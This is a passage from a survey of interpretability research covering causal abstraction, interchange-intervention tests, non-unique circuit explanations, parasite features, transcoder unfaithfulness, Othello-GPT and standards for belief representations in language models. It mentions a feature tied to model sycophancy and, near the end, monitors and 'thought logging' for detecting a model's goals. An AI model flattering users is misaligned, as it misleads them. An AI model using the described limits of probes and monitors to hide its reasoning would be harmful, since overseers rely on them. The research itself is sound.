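| Fitting a simple model to the network's outputs | The input determines the output, with nothing in between |
| Mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect passes through one part | The input affects the part, and the part affects the output |
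| Ablating a part, erasing a concept or isolating a circuit | The output depends on the input and on a switch that records whether the intervention took place |
| Interchange interventions | Any graph the researcher proposes |

The 2025 version of causal abstraction theory treats probes, sparse autoencoders and DAS as ways of redescribing the same activations with new variables, as rotating the two neurons by 20 degrees did. Earlier versions could match each variable only with its own group of neurons. The 2025 version adds interventions that edit part of what a group of neurons computes and preserve the rest, so two variables can share the same neurons. Sparse autoencoders fit the theory only approximately, because they never reconstruct activations perfectly.

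Using one framework for all these methods shows what each leaves out, though it doesn't make their findings more reliable. Fitting a model to the outputs can't distinguish two networks that produce the same outputs by different means. Ablation can show that a network uses a concept, but not how, because the algorithm it tests has only an on/off switch for the concept and no variable for the concept's values. If an interchange analysis succeeds, researchers can use it to control the network, but being able to steer a network doesn't mean an interchange analysis will succeed. Steering may change activations that are identical for every input, where an interchange intervention would replace a value with itself.

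The framework also allows for degrees of success. A researcher chooses how to compare outputs, which interventions to include, and how to summarise the results. Interchange-intervention accuracy is an average, while some earlier work used the worst case. The worst case suits safety better because an average of 99% can hide failures on the inputs people worry about most.

### Finding out what 0.78 means

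Several papers from 2026 try to get more from the test than a single number. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) address the problem that an average doesn't show where an explanation fails. They trained the small language model GPT-2 to compute "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a comparison between two tokens. The model got 99.7% of the answers right. They then used DAS to test the hypothesis that an activation in the seventh layer already held the final answer, and found an accuracy of about 0.78.

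To find out why, Li and colleagues compared pairs of inputs and linked the two if swaps worked in both directions. Then they looked for a large group in which almost all the inputs were linked to each other. For most inputs in this group, "A and B" was false, so the answer was C, and an activation that tracked only C would have looked as if it held the answer. They added "A and B" to the algorithm as a separate variable, found a nearly perfect match for it, and repeated the process until they had recovered the whole formula.

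If researchers select inputs because the swaps worked on them, the score on those inputs will be high. Li and colleagues guarded against this by training a classifier that could predict which group new inputs belonged to. They also report high accuracy within the other group, but this is weak evidence because the answer is always true when "A and B" is true, so swaps within that group have little chance to fail. The method is most convincing as a way to improve a hypothesis, which researchers can then test on new inputs.

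### How certain a score is

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* deals with a more basic omission, which is that researchers often report an accuracy without saying how uncertain it is. If a researcher decides beforehand to test $n$ random pairs, then with 95% confidence the true accuracy is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one. For 100 pairs this is 0.136, so a score of 0.88 means that the true accuracy is probably somewhere between 0.74 and 1. That is clearly above 0.5, but it would not separate this algorithm from a rival that scored 0.80. Getting the margin down to 0.05 takes 738 pairs.

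The formula fails if the researcher watches the results come in and stops when they look good. The paper gives intervals that stay valid however often the researcher looks. The simplest version widens the margin at 100 pairs to about 0.26, for a range of 0.62 to 1. Another version, which accounts for how much the results vary, needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the paper's experiments. Researchers can also concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, provided they give those results less weight in the average.

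All these guarantees apply to a stated population of inputs and interventions. Swapping a tenth of the variables at a time is a milder test than swapping half, so the two accuracies measure different things. A narrow interval around 0.95 also would not correct a mistake such as reading BERT's two stored words as a relation.

### Checking more than the output

In the most serious of the 2026 criticisms, Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that interchange-intervention accuracy uses only the algorithm's output after a swap, although the abstract definition gives the algorithm variables, rules and a graph. Two algorithms that give the same outputs on the tested swaps therefore receive the same score, even if their internal structures differ.

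In the equality task, for example, the algorithm that stores left and right and the one that stores only left give identical answers whenever left is swapped. A perfect score for left is therefore equally good evidence for both, and does not show whether the network has a separate variable for right. Testing right as well would help, but only with this pair of algorithms.

Muratore and Mathis conclude that researchers needn't write a full algorithm. They use a "semantic program" instead, which lists the possible answers and gives a rule for what a swap should do. In one example, the base question is what colour coconuts are, and the four options are labelled X, C, P and A. Brown is the second option, so the answer is C. If the fourth option is correct in the source question, swapping in its position should change the base answer to A. The researcher specifies only the labels and the rule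 that the source's position replaces the base's. The position comes from the network's answer to the source question, so the researcher doesn't need to know the correct answers.

With the same amount of data and training, this method worked about as well as the usual supervised method on a standard benchmark. On science questions, it tracked the network's own answers, including the wrong ones, better than a method trained on the correct answers. It also produced a chosen answer without a source prompt in 94.8% of the cases tested. Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps, because more flexible alignments make a successful match less informative.

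It makes sense to save this effort when the goal is to find or control a variable. But the gap that Muratore and Mathis identified remains, because a semantic program has no graph to test. Evidence for a particular algorithm still requires examining its intermediate steps.

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, propose a stricter definition that does cover those steps. Each rule in the algorithm must correspond to a definite piece of the network. If $c$ is a rule and $\pi(c)$ is the matching piece, then translating the piece's inputs and applying the rule must give the same result as running the piece and translating its output:

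$$c \circ \tau = \tau \circ \pi(c)$$

In the equality network, the rule for left would have to match the computation of $p$ regardless of what happens later. It does, since $|a-b|$ is 0 exactly when $a$ and $b$ are the same. The rule for the output would have to match the computation of $s$ for all values of $p$ and $q$, and it does for the values the inputs can produce. Lorenz and Tull prove when an ordinary abstraction meets the stricter standard, but they leave open how often typical examples meet it.

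## Whether passing the test singles out one explanation

Testing a second variable can separate the two rival algorithms for the equality task. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers accept any one-to-one function as the alignment map, a network that solves a task will pass every interchange test for practically any algorithm that solves the same task. A perfect score would then not show which algorithm the network uses.

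Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction. Researchers use rotations because they tend to assume the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store information along straight directions.

### How a lookup table can pass

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
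- No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce exactly the same activations.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations from which the network gives that answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have a neuron of its own, in an order that fits the algorithm's steps, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
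- The network gives the right answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for language models. They prove, for example, that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly meets the second assumption if its numbers have unlimited precision.

A tiny network illustrates the idea of the proof. It takes two bits and outputs true if they are equal. Inputs 1 to 4 are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). One of its layers has two neurons, and the later layers output true whenever the first neuron's activation is positive.

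An alignment map may redescribe this layer's activations as any pair of numbers, as long as different activations get different pairs. Suppose the map writes the input's number twice, so that the activations for the input (0, 1) become (2, 2). Either number then identifies the input, which is enough to look up the value of any variable in any algorithm.

A researcher assigns the first number to the algorithm's variable and leaves the second one alone. Taking the variable's value from a run on (1, 1) and putting it into a run on (0, 1) gives the pair (4, 2). No ordinary input produces this pair, so the map can translate it back into any activations not already matched to another pair. The researcher works out what the algorithm would answer after the swap and picks activations that make the network give the same answer.

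Suppose algorithm A stores whether both bits are 1, and answers true if both are 1 or both are 0. Algorithm B stores the first bit and answers true if it equals the second.

| Base | Source | Pair after the swap | A's answer | B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 2) | true | true |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (4, 1) | true | false |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 3) | false | true |

The algorithms disagree about (4, 1), so the map for A sends this pair to activations with a positive first number, and the map for B sends it to activations with a negative first number. The same network passes both tests on all 16 combinations of base and source. The network contributes very little to these results, since it only has to keep the four inputs apart and be able to give either answer, and the table supplies the rest.

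The full proof builds a table like this layer by layer for an infinite list of inputs. Unused activations always remain for the next input, because the activations that lead to a given answer form a continuous range, and even an infinite list can't use up every point in it.

### What flexible maps learned

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. To see what happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network, which can convert activations into new numbers and back without losing information.

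On the equality task, rotations did badly by the third layer, but flexible maps matched the two comparisons almost perfectly in all three layers. The flexible maps' scores therefore gave no evidence about where the network makes the comparisons. The most flexible map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

Another experiment is more worrying because the right answer was known. The task was to decide whether the middle of three pairs of objects matches and at least one of the other two pairs does. One algorithm stores whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one other pair matches. A second stores whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second. With rotations, the algorithm each network was trained to use scored perfectly,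 while the other scored only about 0.65 or 0.75. With flexible maps, the two algorithms scored almost the same.

Flexible maps did not always succeed. None scored much above 50% for the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues suspect their maps were too small.

They also tested Pythia language models on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two largest of the four models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Flexible maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm with models of all four sizes with near-perfect accuracy when the weights were random, and with the two smaller trained models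 less accurately.

The training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for the test, the flexible map failed on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. On the trained model, it still scored perfectly, and a rotation did reasonably well.

This makes the theorem much less of a problem in practice. The map on the random model had apparently learned what to do with particular names, much like the lookup table. The trained model has something that carries over to new names, so a test with new names can distinguish it from a model that never learned the task. But the experiment involved only one algorithm, so it doesn't show that new names would reveal which of two algorithms a trained network uses. In the experiments with pairs of objects, flexible maps still matched the wrong algorithm even though the test inputs were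 new random lists of numbers.

### Thousands of explanations for a small network

Explanations can fail to be unique even without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to search exhaustively for explanations.

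They first ran every possible subset of the network, or circuit, on its own and kept the ones that always gave the right answer. For each of these, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its variables under interchange interventions.

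| What they searched for | How many fitted perfectly |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR on their own | 85 |
| Ways to read each circuit as logic gates | 535.8 on average |
| Ways to match either of two algorithms to neurons | 159 |

One of the two algorithms checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both matched the network perfectly in more than one place. Méloux and colleagues had a list of 56 possible algorithms but tried only these two on this network.

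As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

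These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Circuits didn't have to be minimal, so two circuits that differ by one useless connection are counted separately. Running a circuit on its own tests only whether it is sufficient. The two algorithms are harder to dismiss, because they store different things and both passed the causal test.

Larger models have similar problems. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that researchers could reasonably make either way, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. The second result is more serious than finding interchangeable circuits, because the explanation then depends on who did the analysis.

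*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested how many neurons in a group are needed to change a model's answer. One two-step question about *The Lion King* has the answer "Scar", and answering it requires identifying Simba first. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and gave them the activations they have when the question is only about the main character, which made the model answer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that four neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B. Across questions like this, either of two sets with no neurons in common could often change the answer. Such sets existed for 3 of the 10 questions where the full group worked in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. They were more common when the model was less confident in its answer, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for low confidence after seeing some of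 the results.

Whether it matters that several explanations pass the test depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that a pragmatist could accept several, as long as each can be used to predict and control the network. Physicists likewise use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but give the same predictions. The comparison is reassuring only if the explanations of a network also agree on untried inputs. If they disagree, anyone who relies on the wrong one will eventually make a wrong prediction.

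### Swaps that connect unrelated directions

Restricting alignment maps to rotations blocks the lookup table but leaves other ways to pass the test for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), in which Makelov and colleagues described the interpretability illusion, concerns swaps that replace only part of an activation. The swapped part can combine two directions. One varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The other would affect the output but is dormant, meaning it doesn't vary on ordinary inputs. In the earlier example with three neurons, the swap used information from the first neuron to change the second, which was dormant.

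Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet this definition of an illusion. Anyone who used the definition to screen explanations would therefore reject some that Makelov and colleagues consider sound. Wu and colleagues attribute the illusions Makelov's team saw in practice to how the team trained and evaluated its directions. Part of the dispute is about aims, since a direction can be useful for controlling a model even if the model doesn't use it.

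A newer version of the problem doesn't need a dormant direction. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a grammar rule that no competent model of English follows. Under this rule, the gender of the subject decides whether the verb is singular or plural, giving "the man next to the counter is" but "the woman next to the counter are".

Suppose, though, that a model has one activation that records gender, −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, but doesn't affect the verb. A second activation determines the verb, which is singular if the activation is negative and plural if it is positive. Both sentences have singular subjects, so the activations are (−2, −1) for the man and (2, −1) for the woman. Now suppose we swap the sentences' values along the diagonal that weights the two activations equally. Putting the woman's value into the man's sentence adds 2 to both activations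 and gives (0, 1), so the verb becomes plural. The opposite swap subtracts 2 from both and gives (0, −3), so the verb stays singular. The absurd rule predicts both results.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that linear maps can produce one whenever a model has one direction that separates the inputs clearly enough and another that controls the output. Rotations can also produce one, under stricter conditions. In Pythia-1b, they found the gender rule using a map that rotates the coordinates and then stretches and slants two of them, which makes it only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

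Unlike the gender rule, the explanation in the second case is one that researchers had seriously proposed. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens. If Llama-3.1-8B does this too, then copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one that worked very well. Within the two dimensions it used, however, one direction separated sums that need a carry from those that don't, and a direction at right angles to it changed the answer. Removing both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model might have compensated, so this doesn't prove that Llama never uses them, but it is strong evidence that the high score came from the map connecting two directions that are separate in the model.

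### A stand-in that works differently

Some methods replace part of a network with something easier to read, but the replacement can compute the same outputs in a different way. For example, researchers replace an MLP with a transcoder and trace circuits through its features instead of through the original neurons. A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but a transcoder also models how the network computed it, so it can be wrong about the mechanism.

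Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example. A network takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each. It uses two neurons per number:

$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

A transcoder trained on varied lists learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then changed the training data so that 5% of it was a single list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed a feature that responded to this list as a whole and produced all three 1s at once. The original network has no such feature. The transcoder memorised the list because training rewards having few active features, and memorising it takes one feature instead of three.

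Changing the input reveals the difference. Suppose the new feature adds the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result in all three places. On (1, 1, 1) it gives (1, 1, 1), just as the network does. If the first number falls to 0.5, the feature alone gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), while the network gives (0.5, 1, 1). Someone who read the circuit from the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the second output depends on the first input.

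Olah's partial remedy is to train the transcoder to match both the MLP's outputs and how they respond to small changes in its inputs. This removed the memorised feature, though it left some others slightly distorted. Olah presents this work as preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a network with superposition. Still, a transcoder replaces only one step of a network at a time and has to give the right result after each step, which leaves much less room for a different mechanism than matching only the final answer would.

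### Rocks that compute

Philosophers met a similar problem long before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks. On a simple view, an object carries out a computation if we can match its successive states with those of the computation. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this view makes the idea trivial. Suppose a computation goes through the states A, B, A, B while a rock in the sun warms from 10 to 13 degrees. If we label 10 and 12 degrees "A" and 11 and 13 degrees "B", the rock counts as carrying out the computation, but only because of how we chose the labels, as with the lookup table.

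David Chalmers replied that an object implements a computation only if each part of the computation's state corresponds to a separate part of the object, and these parts affect one another as the computation requires, even in situations that never arise. The rock fails because its temperature has no separate parts, and nothing ensures that it would have gone through the right states if the computation had begun differently.

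Causal abstraction seems to make Chalmers's demands precise, since it gives each variable its own place and tests what would happen if the variable changed. The 2025 theorem shows that a system can meet even these demands trivially, so Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, read it as a stronger triviality argument. The theorem doesn't go quite as far as Putnam's and Searle's arguments, because it applies only to networks that already give the right answers, and not to things like rocks that solve no task.

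Geiger and colleagues accept the result and keep the definition. They hold that a network implements every algorithm that some alignment map can match to it, but that most of these implementations explain very little. They describe a circuit for the equality task that stores the left comparison and the final answer, but not the right comparison. We can still calculate the right comparison, because it is true exactly when the left comparison equals the answer. With this translation, the circuit implements the algorithm that makes both comparisons. But to change "left" without changing "right", we have to rewrite how the circuit computes its answer, so it is strange to describe this as changing one variable.

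They argue that an implementation is explanatory if it helps us predict what the system will do in new situations. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, the same method should work for arrows as soon as the child can tell up from down. If the child fails with arrows, the explanation was too broad. They cite 2025 work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables that researchers had located with linear maps helped predict how well language models would do on altered versions of a task.

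This answer is good enough for anyone who wants to predict what a network will do, but not for a mechanist who wants to know what it is doing now. Geiger and colleagues think that if we cared only about one fixed set of inputs and outputs, it would be hard to ask for more than causal abstraction provides. The toy network from the beginning, which copies its first input through $h_1$, suggests otherwise. Suppose we match $h_1$ with a variable in an algorithm that copies the *second* input into that variable and outputs it. On (3, 3), setting both the variable and $h_1$ to 5 makes the algorithm and the network output 5. Every such test on equal inputs succeeds, but the algorithm is wrong about which input causes the output.

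### Ways to narrow the choice

Limiting researchers to linear maps has the best experimental support. In the networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to use a known algorithm, rotations identified the right algorithm and flexible maps did not. Linear storage is also plausible because later layers can easily read information that lies along a straight direction. However, some small networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's position in the size of an activation rather than its direction, and a linear map can miss such variables. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. But parasite features show that linear maps can also find variables that the model doesn't use, so passing with a linear map should count only as a first check.

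Another option is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Some preference like this is necessary, because choosing by accuracy alone would favour the least helpful explanation, the circuit itself. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit is a valid interpretation of itself. Geiger and colleagues add that networks seem to develop compressed solutions as they learn to generalise, so a simple algorithm may also be more likely to be the one the network uses. But simplicity didn't single out one explanation in the XOR networks, and Méloux and colleagues ask why a single extra neuron should be enough to reject a completely different account. It is also unclear how to weigh a simple algorithm that needs a complicated alignment map against a complicated algorithm that needs a simple map. Researchers working on probes argued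 for years about a similar trade-off without settling it.

Knowledge from outside the network can also help. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a position paper, proposes that theories of language should limit which alignment maps researchers consider, and that experiments should be able to refute those limits. Grammar would immediately rule out the gender rule, because English verbs don't agree with their subjects in gender. Arithmetic would not have ruled out the hypothesis of a carried one, which looked plausible because people add that way. Background theory can therefore rule out absurd hypotheses, but it can also make a wrong one more attractive if the network solves the problem differently from people.

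Testing on new inputs is the most useful constraint, provided they differ from the old ones in a relevant way. The maps fitted to random Pythia models passed on new sentences that reused old names but failed when the names were new. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits can change substantially when researchers swap the examples of a concept for others with the same meaning, which suggests that some of these circuits partly describe the examples. For the toy network, testing a single pair of unequal inputs would rule out the algorithm that copies the wrong input.

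Even so, passing any number of tests doesn't guarantee passing the next one. If a network and an algorithm agree on $n$ inputs, a neuron can be added to the network that is active only on another input, where it makes the network's answer differ from the algorithm's. The new network passes the same $n$ tests but fails on input $n+1$. Every science faces this problem, but here the extra neuron could cause the rarely triggered misbehaviour that worries developers. For small networks, proofs that cover a whole range of inputs can rule this out within that range. For larger ones, researchers can look for inputs on which the explanations that have passed so far make different predictions, and test those first.

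## When an internal state counts as a representation or a belief

A correct causal account of a network does not by itself show that the network's parts represent anything. In 2024, Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, labeled "sycophancy", that is active when the model flatters people. Even if strengthening this feature makes the model flatter people more, so that the feature both responds to flattery and causes it, the feature may not represent flattery. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may be more like a character trait than a thought about flattery.

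Williams and colleagues trace some of the confusion to the word "feature", which researchers use both for a direction in the activations and for the property it is thought to represent. Philosophers call the direction the vehicle and the property the content. Interventions change the vehicle, and researchers need a theory to infer the content from it. According to Chalmers, most such theories rely on information, use or both. A state may represent cats because it is normally active when there are cats, or because it drives behaviour directed at cats. Theories based on information work less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, and theories based on use often leave several interpretations open.

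### Carrying information, using it and getting it wrong

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, combines the two ideas and adds a third. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about that property, the network uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. She presents these conditions as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition, and shows how to test each one.

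A successful probe shows that a network's internal state contains certain information. To test whether the network uses that information, the researcher removes it, as in amnesic probing, and leaves everything else alone. If the network uses it, performance should get worse in a way that fits the information removed. Suppose a network continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If removing the information about whether the subject is singular makes the two words equally likely, the network was probably using it. If the network switches to "was", the edit has disturbed something about tense.

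The test for misrepresentation starts with a mistake the model makes. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects it of treating "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits the activations until they indicate a noun. If BERT now accepts the sentence, the misrepresentation explains the mistake. Experiments can only approximate this ideal, because the same activations carry information about many properties and nobody can hold all the others fixed.

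*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. But without the possibility of error, it is hard to distinguish representing something from merely correlating with it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that on the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. Smoke therefore can't carry false information that there is a fire, although someone who sees it can falsely believe there is one.

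The possibility of error also helps to decide whether the sycophancy feature represents anything. A feature that stands for "the user is a doctor" misrepresents the user if it is active when the user is a plumber. If a feature merely makes a model flatter people, its activation at an unusual moment causes flattery but doesn't misrepresent anything.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known test case is a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A player therefore has to know the current colour of the discs, which can change many times in a game, to know which moves are legal.

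Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares in the order of play, not the rules or the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal just 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of just 0.02%.

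Othello-GPT's activations contain a great deal of information about the board. Probes with a hidden layer misread only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% in a network with random weights. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums, misread more than 20% at every layer when discs were labelled as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the current player's point of view, and linear probes then read up to 99.6% of squares correctly. The network therefore stores the board in a simpler form than the earlier results had suggested. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that later work found linear board representations even in transformers with one layer and one attention head.

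The labels make such a difference because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. Working out the colour means checking whether two things match, which no weighted sum can do.

To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed. They then compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the network's top predictions (eight predictions if there were eight legal moves), counting each missing legal move and each illegal one as an error. The edits cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, they cut it from 2.59 to 0.06. Those boards are the most convincing cases because the network can't have memorised what to play on them.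 Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square at each layer.

The edits also show that the internal board can differ from the real one, and that the network's moves then follow the internal one. So misrepresentation is possible in principle. Harding's test is more demanding. A researcher would start with an illegal move that the network made without any edit, find an error in the internal board, and check whether correcting it leads the network to make a legal move.

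*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes an experiment on other game-playing models in which an opponent program tried to steer the game into positions where a board probe made many errors. If the models had been misrepresenting the board, they should have played illegal moves, but the program was not effective at making them do so. The paper concludes that the causal connection between the probe's output and the models' behavior is limited. The probe may have misread an accurate internal board, or the models may have found legal moves by another route, so researchers can't assume that a network shares its probe's errors.

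Othello-GPT seems to have another way to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes has all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where a probe can read the whole board correctly. By then few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the internal board still changes the model's moves late in the game, so the board remains one cause of them, though perhaps not the only one. The evidence that the model carries information about the board and uses it is about as strong as the evidence for any network, but the evidence that it can misrepresent the board is weaker.

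### Four standards for belief

Othello-GPT has at most a representation of one small world, whereas a language model might have beliefs about almost anything. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for an internal representation of truth, meaning some way for a model to mark a sentence as true or false and to use that mark in working out what to write. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief from behaviour don't work. If a person would rather win a dollar for rain than for snow, we can infer that they think rain is more likely. We can't pay a language model, and it is unclear whether it would care about the money.

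They propose four standards, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: it marks statements correctly on subjects where the model ought to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it treats a statement and its denial as opposites, gives rephrasings the same mark, and also works on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
- *Uniformity*: it takes the same form across subjects, so that a method that works on cities also works on the sizes of numbers.
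- *Use*: the model relies on it, in the way that people rely on beliefs, to determine its output.

High probe accuracy alone doesn't show that an internal state counts as a representation or a belief, because it is too easy to achieve. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that could distinguish true statements from false ones, but their data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

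For example, suppose a model has one activation, $t$, that records whether a statement is true, and another, $a$, that records whether the city and country in the statement match, ignoring any "not". A probe trained only on statements without negations might add the two.

| Statement | $t$ | $a$ | Probe's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rome is the capital of France | −1 | −1 | −2 |
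| Paris is not the capital of France | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rome is not the capital of France | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The toy probe classifies its training data perfectly but is useless on negations, even though the toy model does represent truth. A truth probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a model has no beliefs. Adding negated sentences to the training data would fix the toy probe, but the real probes still failed after some training on other negated sentences.

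Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer who is 70% sure that it is even should be 30% sure that it is odd. Collin Burns and colleagues used this idea in 2022 to train a probe without telling it which statements were true. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this probe was also unreliable when they rephrased sentences using negation. A probe trained for coherence might also find something other than the model's beliefs, such as what most Westerners believe or what is true in a well-plotted novel, because these are at least roughly coherent too.

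The evidence on uniformity is mixed. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements could differ even between closely related sets of sentences, such as statements about cities and their negations. One possible explanation they gave was that models represent the truth of various kinds of statement but have no single feature for truth. They also found that probes for logically complex sentences worked better at later layers, which would make sense if a model evaluates "A" and "B" before it evaluates "A and B". Herrmann and Levinstein say that a representation could still count as uniform if researchers had a general method for predicting its location.

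To test whether a model uses the direction they had found, Marks and Tegmark asked it whether statements were true. They moved its activations from the "true" side of the direction to the "false" side, or the reverse, and measured how the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" changed. This is good evidence that the direction affects explicit judgements. A belief should also affect what a model does when nobody asks about truth. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model advises someone who has to go out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If editing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" led it to recommend the newspaper, that would be much better evidence of belief.

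Work from 2025 and 2026 gives reasons to test more strictly whether a model uses a representation. Wang and Veitch could often make a model more truthful by editing random attention heads, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model stores its beliefs. A supposed truth variable that passes both a probe test and a swapping test might also be one of the parasite features that Sutter, Yao and colleagues described. Marks and Tegmark's direction is less exposed to these problems because they didn't train it to produce particular answers. Even so, these results mean that researchers should test use on new subjects and on decisions, not just on the words "True" and "False".

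It is also hard to predict how a belief should affect a model's behavior without knowing the model's goals. More accurate beliefs can help an adviser inform people or mislead them, depending on whether the adviser is honest. This problem hardly arises with Othello-GPT, because its task is just to give legal moves.

### Why a list of concepts is not enough

If a monitor detects that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a model, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", as Chalmers points out. Even if we knew the whole statement, we would still need to know whether the model believes it or has it as a goal. If a bank's model represents that some group is often refused loans, it might be doing either, and the two would call for very different responses.

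Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions propositional attitudes because each is an attitude towards a proposition, something that can be true or false. Chalmers wants researchers to interpret AI systems in terms of these attitudes, and challenges them to develop "thought logging", which would record a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move.

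Each entry in a log of a system's attitudes needs a proposition, an attitude, a time and sometimes a degree of confidence. A complete log would be endless, because anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that "Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese", and the second half could be replaced with any other claim. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes active at the time, which would be in the activations, and leaving out the inactive ones in the weights. A better log would also show which attitudes led to others and which mechanisms produced them.

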